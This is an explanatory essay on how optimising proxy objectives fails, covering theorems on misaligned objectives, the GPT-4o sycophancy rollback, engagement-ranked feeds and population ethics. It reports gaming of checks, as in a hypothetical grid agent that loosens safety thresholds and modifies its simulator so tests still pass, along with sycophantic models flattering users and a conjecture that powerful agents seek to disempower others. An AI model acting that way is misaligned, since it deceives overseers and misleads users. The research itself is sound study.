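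In this example welfare never drops below 10, because water quality can't fall below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers cases where welfare can fall much further. Suppose that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Then optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually bring welfare to or below any given level, however low, as long as some omitted attribute can fall far enough. This happens whatever optimisation method the planner uses.

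Suppose water quality can fall without limit, and each extra unit of catch lowers it by twice as much as the one before (1 unit, then 2, then 4). Ten extra units of catch then lower water quality by 1,023 units, and the planner can still raise its score by continuing. If every unit of catch lowered water quality by half a unit, the trade would stay worthwhile forever and the theorem would not apply. The result therefore depends on trades getting worse as the planner continues, either because more of the same thing adds less to welfare or because producing it sacrifices more of something else.

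Referees who reviewed *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS criticised these assumptions. One thought that the result depended heavily on requiring welfare and resource use to rise with every attribute, and that the setting was too restricted to apply directly to any real reinforcement-learning problem. Another doubted that a fixed list of numbers could represent human preferences at all. The paper has no experiments, so its only evidence for the danger is a proof about a simple world.

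The model also gives omitted attributes a weight of zero, and an attribute that is merely undervalued fares better than an omitted one. In the two-attribute example, a proxy that gives water quality a tenth of its proper weight leaves welfare at 10.9, and one that gives it half its proper weight leaves welfare at 13.4. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an agent that values both a firm's expected profit and a proxy score from an unauthorised task. The agent weighs the profit lost by diverting another unit of capacity against the gain in score, so it stops diverting capacity at some point. But designers can give weight only to the attributes they have thought of.

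### Why competence can be more dangerous than ignorance

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, derive a lower limit on how much designers would have to tell a system about their preferences to make it safe to maximise a proxy. They study objectives that score only outcomes, which they call consequentialist, and leave aside objectives that judge actions directly, such as imitating what a person would do. The designers fix the proxy in advance. The system then learns how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

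Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing what two kinds of ignorant system can achieve. A system that knows nothing about the world or the designers' wishes can at best achieve the contemporary value. Their example is a robot with an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there. A system that understands the world completely but maximises an arbitrary objective, such as a superintelligent robot that rearranges the world to suit a random scoring rule, can at best achieve the primordial value. They consider settings where the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is much higher. They choose a safety threshold between the two and count anything below it as catastrophic.

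Write T for that threshold and e for the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. Write p for the chance that a capable system could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, taking whichever outcome is easiest. To keep expected performance at or above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least this much information about the designers' true preferences, in bits:

(1/p) × [T × log2(T/e) + (1 − T) × log2((1 − T)/(1 − e))].

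The part in square brackets grows as e shrinks, since it takes more information to pick out a safe outcome when safe outcomes are rare. The factor 1/p is there because the designers need fallbacks in case an outcome they have picked out turns out to be impossible. The theorem assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, so knowing how good one outcome is doesn't help predict how good another is. It also assumes that the designers' preferences are unrelated to what the system can achieve.

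The limit is not alarming when the numbers are moderate. If T is 0.5 and e is 0.01, the part in brackets comes to 2.3 bits. If p is also one in a million, the designers need at least 2.3 million bits, or about 300 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photo files. Marklund and colleagues argue that real tasks involve far more extreme numbers. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid, where an outcome is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs. Specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and the designers might need millions or billions of fallbacks.

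That estimate depends heavily on the independence assumption, which is hard to accept. Someone who knows that a blackout is bad in one city can infer that it is bad in the next. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes fall into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, and the values of different groups are unrelated. They argue that this hardly reduces the number of fallbacks if all the outcomes in a group are equally attainable. But suppose one group contains every future in which the grid runs normally, and a capable system can nearly always bring about one of them. Then p is close to 1, and the limit shrinks to the part in brackets. The theorem would no longer rule out a short specification, though it would not prove that a short one is enough.

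Marklund and colleagues' explanation of why competence is dangerous also applies without such large numbers. Very bad outcomes, like very good ones, are hard to reach by accident. A coding agent that acted at random would struggle to get a single change accepted, let alone black out a region. A competent agent scored on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests could cause much more harm. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so it might loosen the thresholds that trigger them, then modify the simulator so that the tests still pass. They compare this with reports of AI agents that altered the tests used to score their code. Designers can't list every such trick in advance, though they can forbid the ones they notice.

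*Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes Alexander Pan and colleagues (2022), who similarly found that more capable agents often get a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than less capable ones.

However, the model assumes that random behaviour is safe. This is reasonable for a system whose changes other people can block, but much less so for one that directly controls something fragile. In the invented fishery, a planner that chose between cautious and intensive fishing by coin toss would run a 5 per cent risk of collapse each season, so the stock would have only a 36 per cent chance of lasting 20 seasons.

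Marklund and colleagues conclude that designers who use a fixed objective of this kind can avoid catastrophe only by limiting the system's capability. They also prove that a limited system can be useful, a result they call Goldilocks' law. Some combination of proxy and strength of optimisation beats the contemporary value, however little information the designers can convey. The main condition is that the policies that look best to an ignorant system must sometimes differ in how good they are. The model uses a form of soft maximisation, in which a penalty for straying from those policies limits the optimisation. Developers do something similar when they keep a language model close to its earlier version during further training, or stop the training early. The theorem doesn't give the size of the gain or a method for finding the right strength.

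### Can anyone locate the breaking point?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can work out in advance how strongly to optimise. A trained model almost never satisfies its training objective exactly, because developers have finite networks, data and computing power, and the objective never captures everything they want. Whether further optimisation helps or harms depends on the resulting errors, especially on how extreme the largest are. To know this, developers would have to compare the score with their true goal, but they use a proxy because they can't write that goal down.

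Maier and colleagues infer that the harmful version of Goodhart's law is a plausible default for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation. They want developers to set a limit on principle, either by stopping optimisation early enough to leave a safety margin or by restricting what the model can represent.

Maier and colleagues make a stronger case that nobody knows how the errors behave than that harm should be the default expectation. If nobody knows, the errors may be benign. Maier and colleagues expect harm because a general-purpose system can go wrong in many ways that the proxy does not constrain. That is a reason to expect large errors, but optimisation does worse than chance only if the largest errors favour bad outcomes, and this reason doesn't establish that they do. The proposed limit also has a problem, because developers who can't locate the breaking point can't be sure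 that their safety margin is wide enough.

People can also recognise a goal they can't write down. A fisheries authority that could never define welfare in a formula could still visit 200 households and see whether they were eating properly. These visits can show that the score and people's welfare have begun to diverge, though they can't locate the breaking point beforehand.

### Whether feedback repairs the proxy

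Economists have long studied incomplete contracts, which leave things out. According to *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), people sometimes write such contracts on purpose and plan to renegotiate them as they learn more. Designers of AI systems could treat an objective the same way.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out when revising the proxy during optimisation succeeds in their model. At regular intervals, the designers look at the state of the world and then keep the proxy, change it or switch the planner off. In the two-attribute example, they would start by rewarding the catch. Once the catch passed 7.1, spending a unit of resources on water quality would raise welfare more than spending it on the catch, so they would reward water quality instead. Repeatedly switching between the two rewards would keep welfare near its peak.

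The guarantee of steady improvement has several conditions. The planner must lower an omitted attribute only as far as raising the proxy requires. Otherwise, it might greatly reduce water quality for a tiny gain in catch, and the designers could guarantee nothing better than switching it off at once. The planner must also change the world slowly compared with how quickly people react. The designers must know which attributes currently add most to welfare for the resources they use.

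A referee for NeurIPS objected that this last condition requires knowing the true welfare function, and that designers who knew it could use it as the objective. The objection is largely right about the general theorem, whose proxies come from that function. It is weaker when the proxy covers a single attribute, because the designers only have to judge which attribute matters most at the moment. People can often judge this without a formula, but they can't consider an attribute they have never thought of.

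Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to make the planner hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in a well-chosen proxy is a real gain. Combined with regular updates, this leads to the best possible state in their model. The same referee pointed out that the remedy could have absurd results in a world that changes by itself. If the proxy left out the height of a growing tree, the planner would have to keep cutting the tree back. A fishery planner would likewise have to suppress natural swings in the numbers of every species its proxy ignored.

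Marklund and colleagues prove their theorems only for proxies that designers fix in advance, so the theorems do not settle whether feedback would be enough. They expect continual updating to do better, since designers could react to what the system does and the system could ask about outcomes it was unsure of. They leave open when this would avert catastrophe.

Feedback can correct a shared error only if it comes from a different source than the score. Medical examinations of fifty people might reveal that the fish was poor food, but weighing the catch of another million households would not. The results must also arrive before the stock is lost. In the invented fishery, a single season of intensive fishing creates a 10 per cent chance that they will arrive too late.

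## Feeds and chatbots tuned on totals over their users

User ratings can themselves be the proxy that fails. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. In a first explanation that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, described the training and the tests in more detail.

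### The GPT-4o update

In the last stage of OpenAI's training, reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the model's replies on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. OpenAI decides how much weight each signal gets. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

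Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings get a fifth of the weight, the frank reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If a second new signal gives the same scores as the ratings and takes another fifth, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. A developer who tested either new signal by itself would have seen the frank reply win.

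Before releasing the combined model, OpenAI ran it on fixed sets of questions. The results of these offline tests generally looked good, but none of the offline tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it, but this was weak evidence because the test partly counted the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the new signal used.

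A few of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly name sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable figures and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

The release reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before each conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

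OpenAI then promised that behavioural problems, including deception and personality, could block a release even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. In principle, a few testers can now outweigh a favourable average over thousands of users. The two accounts give no reward weights, test scores or estimate of how many people the update harmed, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

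### Whether assistants still flatter

Sycophancy was not limited to that update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human respondents did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51 per cent of cases on average.

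In one of the experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a franker one. Those who talked to the sycophantic model felt about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, participants also rated sycophantic replies as better and were more inclined to use the model again. The other person in the conflict may never get an apology but doesn't rate the reply, so a developer who added up ratings would count the user's satisfaction and miss that person's loss.

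Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4o and models of its generation, so their figures don't cover newer commercial assistants. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) examined three small open models in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. The finished versions of these models sided with the user's stated views on 92 to 94 per cent of opinion questions. The models abandoned correct answers 43 to 68 per cent of the time when a user pushed back.

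Yang and colleagues also question whether approval is the main cause of sycophancy. Developers first train a model to predict text, then to imitate example replies, and then, in preference training, to favour the kinds of reply raters prefer. After the imitation stage, the three models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. But the models learned from fixed, published datasets, so the study doesn't test what happens when a company adds live ratings from its own customers.

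Different kinds of sycophancy may arise at different stages of training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports measurements on 13 versions of open models. All the models trained only to predict text already deferred to claims in the prompt. Dropping an answer because the user objected was largely absent from those models but present in every version with further training. This conflicts with Yang and colleagues' results, in which models trained only to predict text gave up correct answers 59 to 78 per cent of the time. The form of the objections may explain part of the difference. Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that escalated to arguments and citations, which a model might follow for the same reason it follows any claim in a prompt.

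*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how flawed human feedback can make a model put agreement before accuracy. It proposes a constraint on preference training that stops sycophancy from rising above the starting model's level, while keeping the result as close as possible to that of ordinary training. If Yang and colleagues are right, that starting level is often the larger problem, and the constraint would not reduce it.

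### How a feed adds up engagement

Social media companies have tuned products on totals for much longer. Early recommender systems relied on star ratings, but, as the Partnership on AI explains, people rarely rated everything they read or watched, so designers turned to behaviour such as clicks, comments and viewing time. They call this engagement. For each post that might appear in a user's feed, the system predicts how likely the user is to react in each way, multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results:

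score = w1 × P(like) + w2 × P(reply) + w3 × P(share) + ...

The posts with the highest scores go to the top. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes this sum as the core of a typical system, which may have hundreds of further terms and adjustments. The paper grew out of a workshop with 18 participants, most of them from large platforms.

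The weights a feed gives to predicted likes and replies can affect its ranking more than the predictions themselves. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) note in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* that X, formerly Twitter, has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Suppose a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a friend's photograph and a 0.1 per cent chance of replying to it. With weights of 1 for a like and 27 for a reply, the photograph scores 0.127. An irritating political post with a 2 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.29, so the feed ranks it above the photograph.

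Ranking one person's feed this way takes nothing from anyone else. The company adds up results across users when it chooses the weights. It tries a new version on some users, compares averages such as clicks or daily visits with those of other users, and keeps the version that does better. Everyone then gets the winning weights, including any minority who react badly to them.

Facebook announced its best-known change of weights in January 2018, saying that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". It gave more weight to comments and shares, especially among friends and family, in the hope of replacing passive scrolling with conversation. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on leaked documents in which Facebook staff warned that the change rewarded outrage, because angry posts attract comments and shares. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook decided in 2021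 to stop using predicted comments or shares to promote political posts.

They also cite an internal Facebook analysis from 2020 that compared how widely posts spread with whether users thought them good or bad for the world. Users rated posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 or 2 per cent, as bad for the world more often than average and as good for it less often. This resembles the theoretical cases in which a score becomes a worse guide at its extreme, though a feed contains many things besides its most popular posts.

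### What users say they want to see

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compares engagement to what people say they want. The researchers recruited 806 US Twitter users in February 2023 and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for each person. They also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed, then showed both sets in random order and asked about every tweet. The effects below are in standard deviations, so 0.5 means the average moved by half the typical spread among the newest-first tweets.

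| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

People slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall but liked its political choices less than the newest-first ones, a difference that an average over all tweets would have hidden. Because the experiment was based on the accounts users had chosen themselves, it also weakens the argument that the algorithm merely gives people the anger they signed up for. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, and the study measured immediate reactions rather than lasting changes.

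Epstein and colleagues found a similar gap on X in autumn 2024. They asked 715 US users about their personal values, such as tradition or care for others, and used a language model to label the values that posts expressed. On a scale from −1 to 1, users' values had an average correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, and −0.15 with those in posts the algorithm promoted. The correlation with promoted posts was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a repeat study, the Republican figure was slightly positive.

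Replies may explain part of this gap. People mostly liked and reposted material that matched their values, but the posts Democrats replied to slightly opposed their values on average. An algorithm that weights replies heavily could count a reply written in disagreement as a sign of approval and show the user more posts like the one they disagreed with. Epstein and colleagues have not tested that explanation causally, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 participants.

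### The companies' case for engagement

Companies can point to what happens when they remove engagement ranking. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed for three months. Cunningham and colleagues report that average time spent fell by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram. The share of views going to untrustworthy sources rose by 70 per cent on Facebook and 20 per cent on Instagram, because the usual ranking also used measures of quality. Several platforms represented at the workshop had run similar comparisons for months or years, and people with chronological feeds kept using the service less.

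Engagement can also mean more than clicks. In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising a mix of clicks and viewing time, and reported fewer clicks at first but more returning users in the long run. In Lawfare, writers with two decades of experience working in and studying large platforms argue that companies care about more than engagement, because a company that wants to last has to keep its platform healthy. Two Pinterest employees quoted in MediaPost warn that optimising purely for engagement can bring up low-quality or even harmful content.

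The experiments on Twitter and X support part of this case. Milli and colleagues' participants slightly preferred the ranked feed, and it made them a little happier as well as angrier. Epstein and colleagues' participants mostly liked and reposted what they agreed with. So engagement contains information about what people value. The case is weaker when companies treat users' return as proof of benefit, because the people Cheng and colleagues exposed to flattery also wanted to come back.

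### Guardrail metrics and the people they miss

Companies rarely decide whether to release a change using one metric alone. They often add guardrail metrics, usually averages, that the change must not lower. A feed team might aim to raise viewing time, for example, and release a change only if average satisfaction and the number of daily users hold steady. Guardrails are hard constraints, but a guardrail on an average, like the total, can miss losses to some users when gains to others offset them.

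Suppose a company tests a change on 100,000 people and measures their satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 100. The change adds 0.5 points for 99 per cent of them and takes 20 points from the other 1 per cent. The average still rises:

0.99 × 0.5 − 0.01 × 20 = 0.295.

The guardrail passes. On a service with 500 million users, the losing 1 per cent would be 5 million people.

A subgroup limit, which blocks any change that lowers the average in any of several groups, can catch this if the company chooses the groups well. Suppose it divides the 100,000 people into 20 groups of 5,000. If all 1,000 losers are in one group, that group's average falls by 3.6 points and the limit blocks the change. If there are 50 losers in each group, every group's average rises by 0.295 points and the change goes ahead. Adding groups helps only up to a point, because it also adds false alarms. With 100 groups and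 a 5 per cent false-alarm rate in each, a harmless change would set off about five alarms.

The company also can't directly count the people a change makes worse off, because each person in an A/B test sees only one version. It can compare the distribution of satisfaction under the two versions, but the bottom of the distribution won't change if those people fall from 90 to 70 on a service where most people score about 70.

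Guardrails also cover only what a company has thought to measure. Before April 2025, the OpenAI safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods as fact, mainly to track progress rather than to block releases.

### Remedies that companies use

Some platforms change the objective for particular kinds of content. Besides Facebook's rule for political posts, two other platforms at the workshop said they ranked political and health content differently from other content. These rules are easier to apply than a limit for each group of users, because a company has to label posts rather than identify vulnerable people. However, they protect those people only if the harm comes from the labelled posts.

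Other platforms reward approval from people who usually disagree. Twitter's Community Notes, which attaches corrections to misleading posts, favours notes that people on both sides of a dispute rate as helpful. A thousand votes from one side count for less than a thousand spread across both, whereas a plain sum would count them equally. Twitter's researchers found that readers rated such notes as more helpful, and Cunningham and colleagues describe a wider belief among platforms that support from diverse users tends to indicate quality.

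Surveys are more common. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop asked users about individual posts, for example whether a post was worth their time. Few people answer, so companies train models to predict what everyone else would have said and add the prediction to the ranking score. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predictions and actual answers, so the predictions explain only about 4 per cent of the variation. Cunningham and colleagues still find that surveys can increase the number of users who stay. Effects on satisfaction with life online or on well-being are usually too small for ordinary experiments to detect.

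Milli and colleagues simulated a feed based entirely on survey answers by keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 they had judged. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's choices. But nearly all the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell without the feed becoming more one-sided. The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so it can't show what would happen on a full platform.

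Surveying users is also unlikely to stop a chatbot from flattering them. Readers of a feed can often recognise that an angry post was a waste of time, but Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the flattering replies more highly when asked. A developer would have to ask someone else, such as the other person in the quarrel, or check later whether the advice turned out well.

Companies measure slow effects with long-run holdout groups, randomly chosen users who don't receive a change until months or years after everyone else. Tests before a launch typically last one or two weeks, and holdouts 6 to 12 months. Measuring for longer can reverse the result. Facebook removed many of its quality measures from the feeds of one random group. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.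 When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy, viewing time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but within three months it had risen above the holdout group's. A guardrail on viewing time in the first few weeks would have blocked this change.

A holdout still compares averages, so a two-year holdout can miss the same 1 per cent that a two-week test misses. The longer period can even make the harm harder to detect, because the people who lost 20 points may leave the service. If the company then surveys only those who remain, the measured gain rises from 0.295 points to 0.5.

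## What happens when the system can change who exists

The average satisfaction of a company's users may rise by accident when unhappy users leave, but a system that maximises the average could learn to drive them away. A system that maximises the sum has an incentive to add people instead, because anyone with a positive score raises the total.

The invented fishery's total was limited to 1,000 a season only because its population was fixed. Suppose the planner can also add households by opening new villages along the coast. A thousand households with 0.8 units each make a total of 800, while 10,000 households with 0.1 units each make 1,000, so the planner chooses the larger population even though its people go hungry. Discounting may not restore the limit. If the population can grow by 20 per cent a season and the discount factor is 0.9, the most each season can add to the discounted total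 is 8 per cent higher than the season before, so that total has no upper bound.

### The Repugnant Conclusion and the utility monster

The crowded coast is a small case of what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) quotes his 1984 claim that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger imaginable population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members have lives "barely worth living".

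Adding up welfare leads straight to this. On a scale where 0 is a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it,

10 billion people × 80 = 800 billion, and

1 trillion people × 1 = 1 trillion.

At a welfare of only 0.01 each, the larger population would need 100 trillion people to reach the same total of 1 trillion. Maximising the sum can also favour a population in which some people suffer terribly. Arrhenius (2011) calls this the Very Repugnant Conclusion in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*. For example, 10 billion people at −50 contribute −500 billion, and 2 trillion people at 1 contribute 2 trillion. The combined total of 1.5 trillion is still higher than the total for 10 billion excellent lives.

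A sum can also favour a single individual. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) describes a utility monster, a being that gains more from each resource than other people lose by giving it up. If an ordinary household gets 1 unit of welfare from a unit of fish and the monster gets 100, however much it has already eaten, a planner that maximises total welfare gives the monster all the fish. A limit on each individual's score would prevent this, but the planner could still raise the total by creating a very large number of people. Parfit compared his vast population to a utility monster whose welfare comes from the number of lives rather than from one extraordinary life.

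Giving more weight to the worst off doesn't remove the problem if each extra person still adds a positive amount. A cap on the total would hold for any number of people, but it creates other problems when outcomes are uncertain.

The problem also arises with small numbers. A forum comment in *Weak repugnant conclusion need not be so repugnant given fixed resources* argues that the same basic principles permit killing one person and replacing them with someone else. A planner that only adds up scores gains 0.1 when a newcomer with 0.6 units replaces a household with 0.5.

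### Averages and critical levels

Maximising the average avoids Parfit's case, since an average of 80 is higher than an average of 1, but it rewards removing people who score low. If 900 households have 0.6 units each and 100 have nothing, the average is 0.54. It rises to 0.6 if the planner makes the hungry households leave.

Maximising the average also leads to the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding people with negative welfare can be better than adding people with positive welfare. If 1,000 people have a welfare of 80, adding 100 people at 70, who have very good lives, lowers the average to 79.1. Adding one person at −100 lowers it only to 79.8. Given only these two options, a system that maximises the average would add the person in torment.

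Maximising average welfare can even favour adding many people with low welfare over adding far fewer with high welfare. Zuber and colleagues point out that cases much like the Repugnant Conclusion arise under averaging when the new people join a population that the choice doesn't affect, such as everyone who lived in the past. Suppose 100 billion such people have a welfare of 0. Adding 1 billion people at 80 raises the average to 0.79, while adding 400 billion people at 1 raises it to 0.80.

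Critical-level views subtract a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare before adding up the total. With a critical level of 10, the 10 billion people at 80 contribute 700 billion, and the trillion people at 1 contribute minus 9 trillion. A vast population at 11 could still have a higher total, but designers can set the level high enough that a life just above it is a decent one. However, lives between 0 and the critical level count as losses even though they are good for the people living them. *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions* (Arrhenius, 1999) gives an example with the same critical level. Adding ten people at 5 contributes −50 and adding one person at −10 contributes −20, so the view ranks adding the one person with a bad life above adding the ten with good lives.

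### Four conditions that form a cycle

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of theorems about such failures. Each shows that no ranking of populations can meet every condition on a short list, although each condition looks reasonable alone. Thomas (2016), in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, gives short proofs of six. One of them uses these four conditions, in each of which other things are equal:

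- **Quality:** some population whose members all have the same very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare, however large.
- **Dominance Addition:** making everyone who already exists better off, while adding people with positive welfare, does not make the outcome worse.
- **Inequality Aversion:** if the worst-off group is large enough, it is at least as good to bring everyone to the same level, anywhere between the best off and the worst off.
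- **Egalitarian Dominance:** if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one has the same welfare, higher than anyone's in the other, the first is better.

Inequality Aversion is weaker than it sounds, because it is compatible with a theory in which a hundred people must rise from 0 to 10 to make up for one person falling from 20 to 10.

Suppose the population that satisfies Quality has 10 billion people at 80, and that 990 billion badly-off people are enough for Inequality Aversion.

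| World | Population | Total | Average | Condition that ranks it against the world above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 billion at 80 | 800 billion | 80 | |
| 2 | 10 billion at 81 and 990 billion at 1 | 1,800 billion | 1.8 | Dominance Addition: not worse |
| 3 | 1 trillion at 2 | 2,000 billion | 2 | Inequality Aversion: at least as good |
| 4 | 1 trillion at 3 | 3,000 billion | 3 | Egalitarian Dominance: better |

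World 4 must therefore be better than world 1. But Quality requires world 1 to be at least as good as world 4, because a welfare of 3 is very low. Together, the four conditions rank the worlds in a cycle, so any rule that ranks all four worlds has to break one of the conditions. The sum breaks Quality, while the average and the critical-level view break Dominance Addition.

Dominance Addition is the easiest to doubt, because the change from world 1 to world 2 creates enormous inequality. Dropping it is not enough, however. Arrhenius's 1999 theorem does without it and uses five other conditions. For each of them he names a rule that breaks it:

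| Rule for ranking populations | What the rule denies |
|---|---|
| Total welfare | Adding some group of excellent lives is at least as good as adding any number of barely good ones |
| Welfare of the best off | Gains to enough of the worst off can make up for losses to the best off |
| Critical-level total | Adding people with positive welfare is at least as good as adding people with negative welfare |
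| Welfare of the worst off | Lifting one person from just below 0 to just above it can't justify ruining any number of excellent lives |
| All populations equally good | An equal population is better if everyone in it is better off than anyone in another of the same size |

### Eckersley's case against a strict objective

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not use an objective function in the strict mathematical sense. Such a function gives a total order, meaning it ranks any two outcomes as better, worse or equal, without cycles. It must therefore violate at least one condition in each of Arrhenius's impossibility theorems. One of Eckersley's examples is software that allocates doctors' time or medical funds, which must at least implicitly trade off different people's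 life span, quality of life and fertility.

Learning the objective from human feedback does not solve this. People who compare the four worlds two at a time may well accept every step of the cycle, and a model that gives each world a single score cannot match all of their answers.

Mixing several goals doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose designers add 10 billion times the average to the total, so that the average and the total count equally when there are 10 billion people. The 10 billion people at 80 then score 1,600 billion, more than the 1,010 billion for the trillion people at 1. But 2 trillion people at 1 score 2,010 billion, so the system would prefer them. Eckersley warns that a weighting that seems right for today's population could make the average practically irrelevant if technology allowed a much larger population.

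Eckersley considers it irresponsible at present for designers to simply decide which condition to give up, because there is so much uncertainty and no political consensus about the choice.

Eckersley's recommendation goes further than the four-condition theorem supports. If the population is fixed, a sum of welfare meets both Inequality Aversion and Egalitarian Dominance, and the other two conditions don't apply. The cycle is therefore not an objection to giving a strict objective to a planner that cannot affect the number of households. Eckersley expects similar conflicts between goals such as freedom, knowledge and fairness, and he cites impossibility results about fairness, but he does not prove that every set of competing goals produces a cycle.

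### Leaving some comparisons open

Eckersley instead proposes making the objective uncertain. One way is to use a partial order, in which one outcome can be better than another, equally good or incomparable. Incomparability differs from equality because a slight improvement to one of two equally good outcomes makes it the better one, while two incomparable outcomes can remain incomparable after such an improvement.

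He proves that such an order must leave at least two conditions in a cycle uncertain. Suppose a system left only Quality uncertain, so that worlds 1 and 4 were incomparable. The other three conditions would make world 2 at least as good as world 1, world 3 at least as good as world 2, and world 4 better than world 3. By transitivity (if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A), world 4 would be at least as good as world 1, which contradicts the assumption that they are incomparable. The same argument works for any other condition and for a cycle of any length, because the remaining steps always connect the two worlds that were supposed to be incomparable.

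Leaving two steps open is enough to avoid a contradiction. If world 1 is incomparable with worlds 2, 3 and 4, the system can still rank those three against each other.

The number of conditions that a system must leave uncertain depends on how they are worded. In the proof, Eckersley assumes that each condition requires one world to be at least as good as another. But Thomas notes that Arrhenius usually words Dominance Addition to require only that the new population is not worse, and an incomparable population is not worse. Under that wording, a system that leaves world 1 incomparable with the rest satisfies Dominance Addition completely and leaves only Quality uncertain, though it must still leave two steps of the cycle undecided.

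Eckersley also proposes that a system use probabilities, holding, for example, that world 4 has a 30 per cent chance of being better than world 1. It could learn these probabilities from many people's judgements about real and imagined cases. Every complete ranking breaks at least one condition in the cycle, so the probabilities of breaking each condition add up to at least 1. With n conditions, at least one must therefore have a chance of 1/n or more of being broken, which is 25 per cent when there are four.

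Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with objectives that are open-ended and certain will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives will do so only when others threaten a wide range of goals. He proves neither conjecture, and the second is doubtful. Money or control of a grid could be useful under every ranking an agent considers possible, so the agent could be unsure which ranking is right and still want them just as much.

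### What a system does when it cannot rank its options

An uncertain objective doesn't determine how a system should act. Eckersley suggests the system could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look for an option that is clearly better, treat the options as equally good or do research to settle the comparison. He thinks none of these is ideal. If the system can estimate the probability that each option is best, it could choose at random among those with a high enough probability. Or it could take the most likely one if its lead over the next is large enough, and otherwise ask for supervision.

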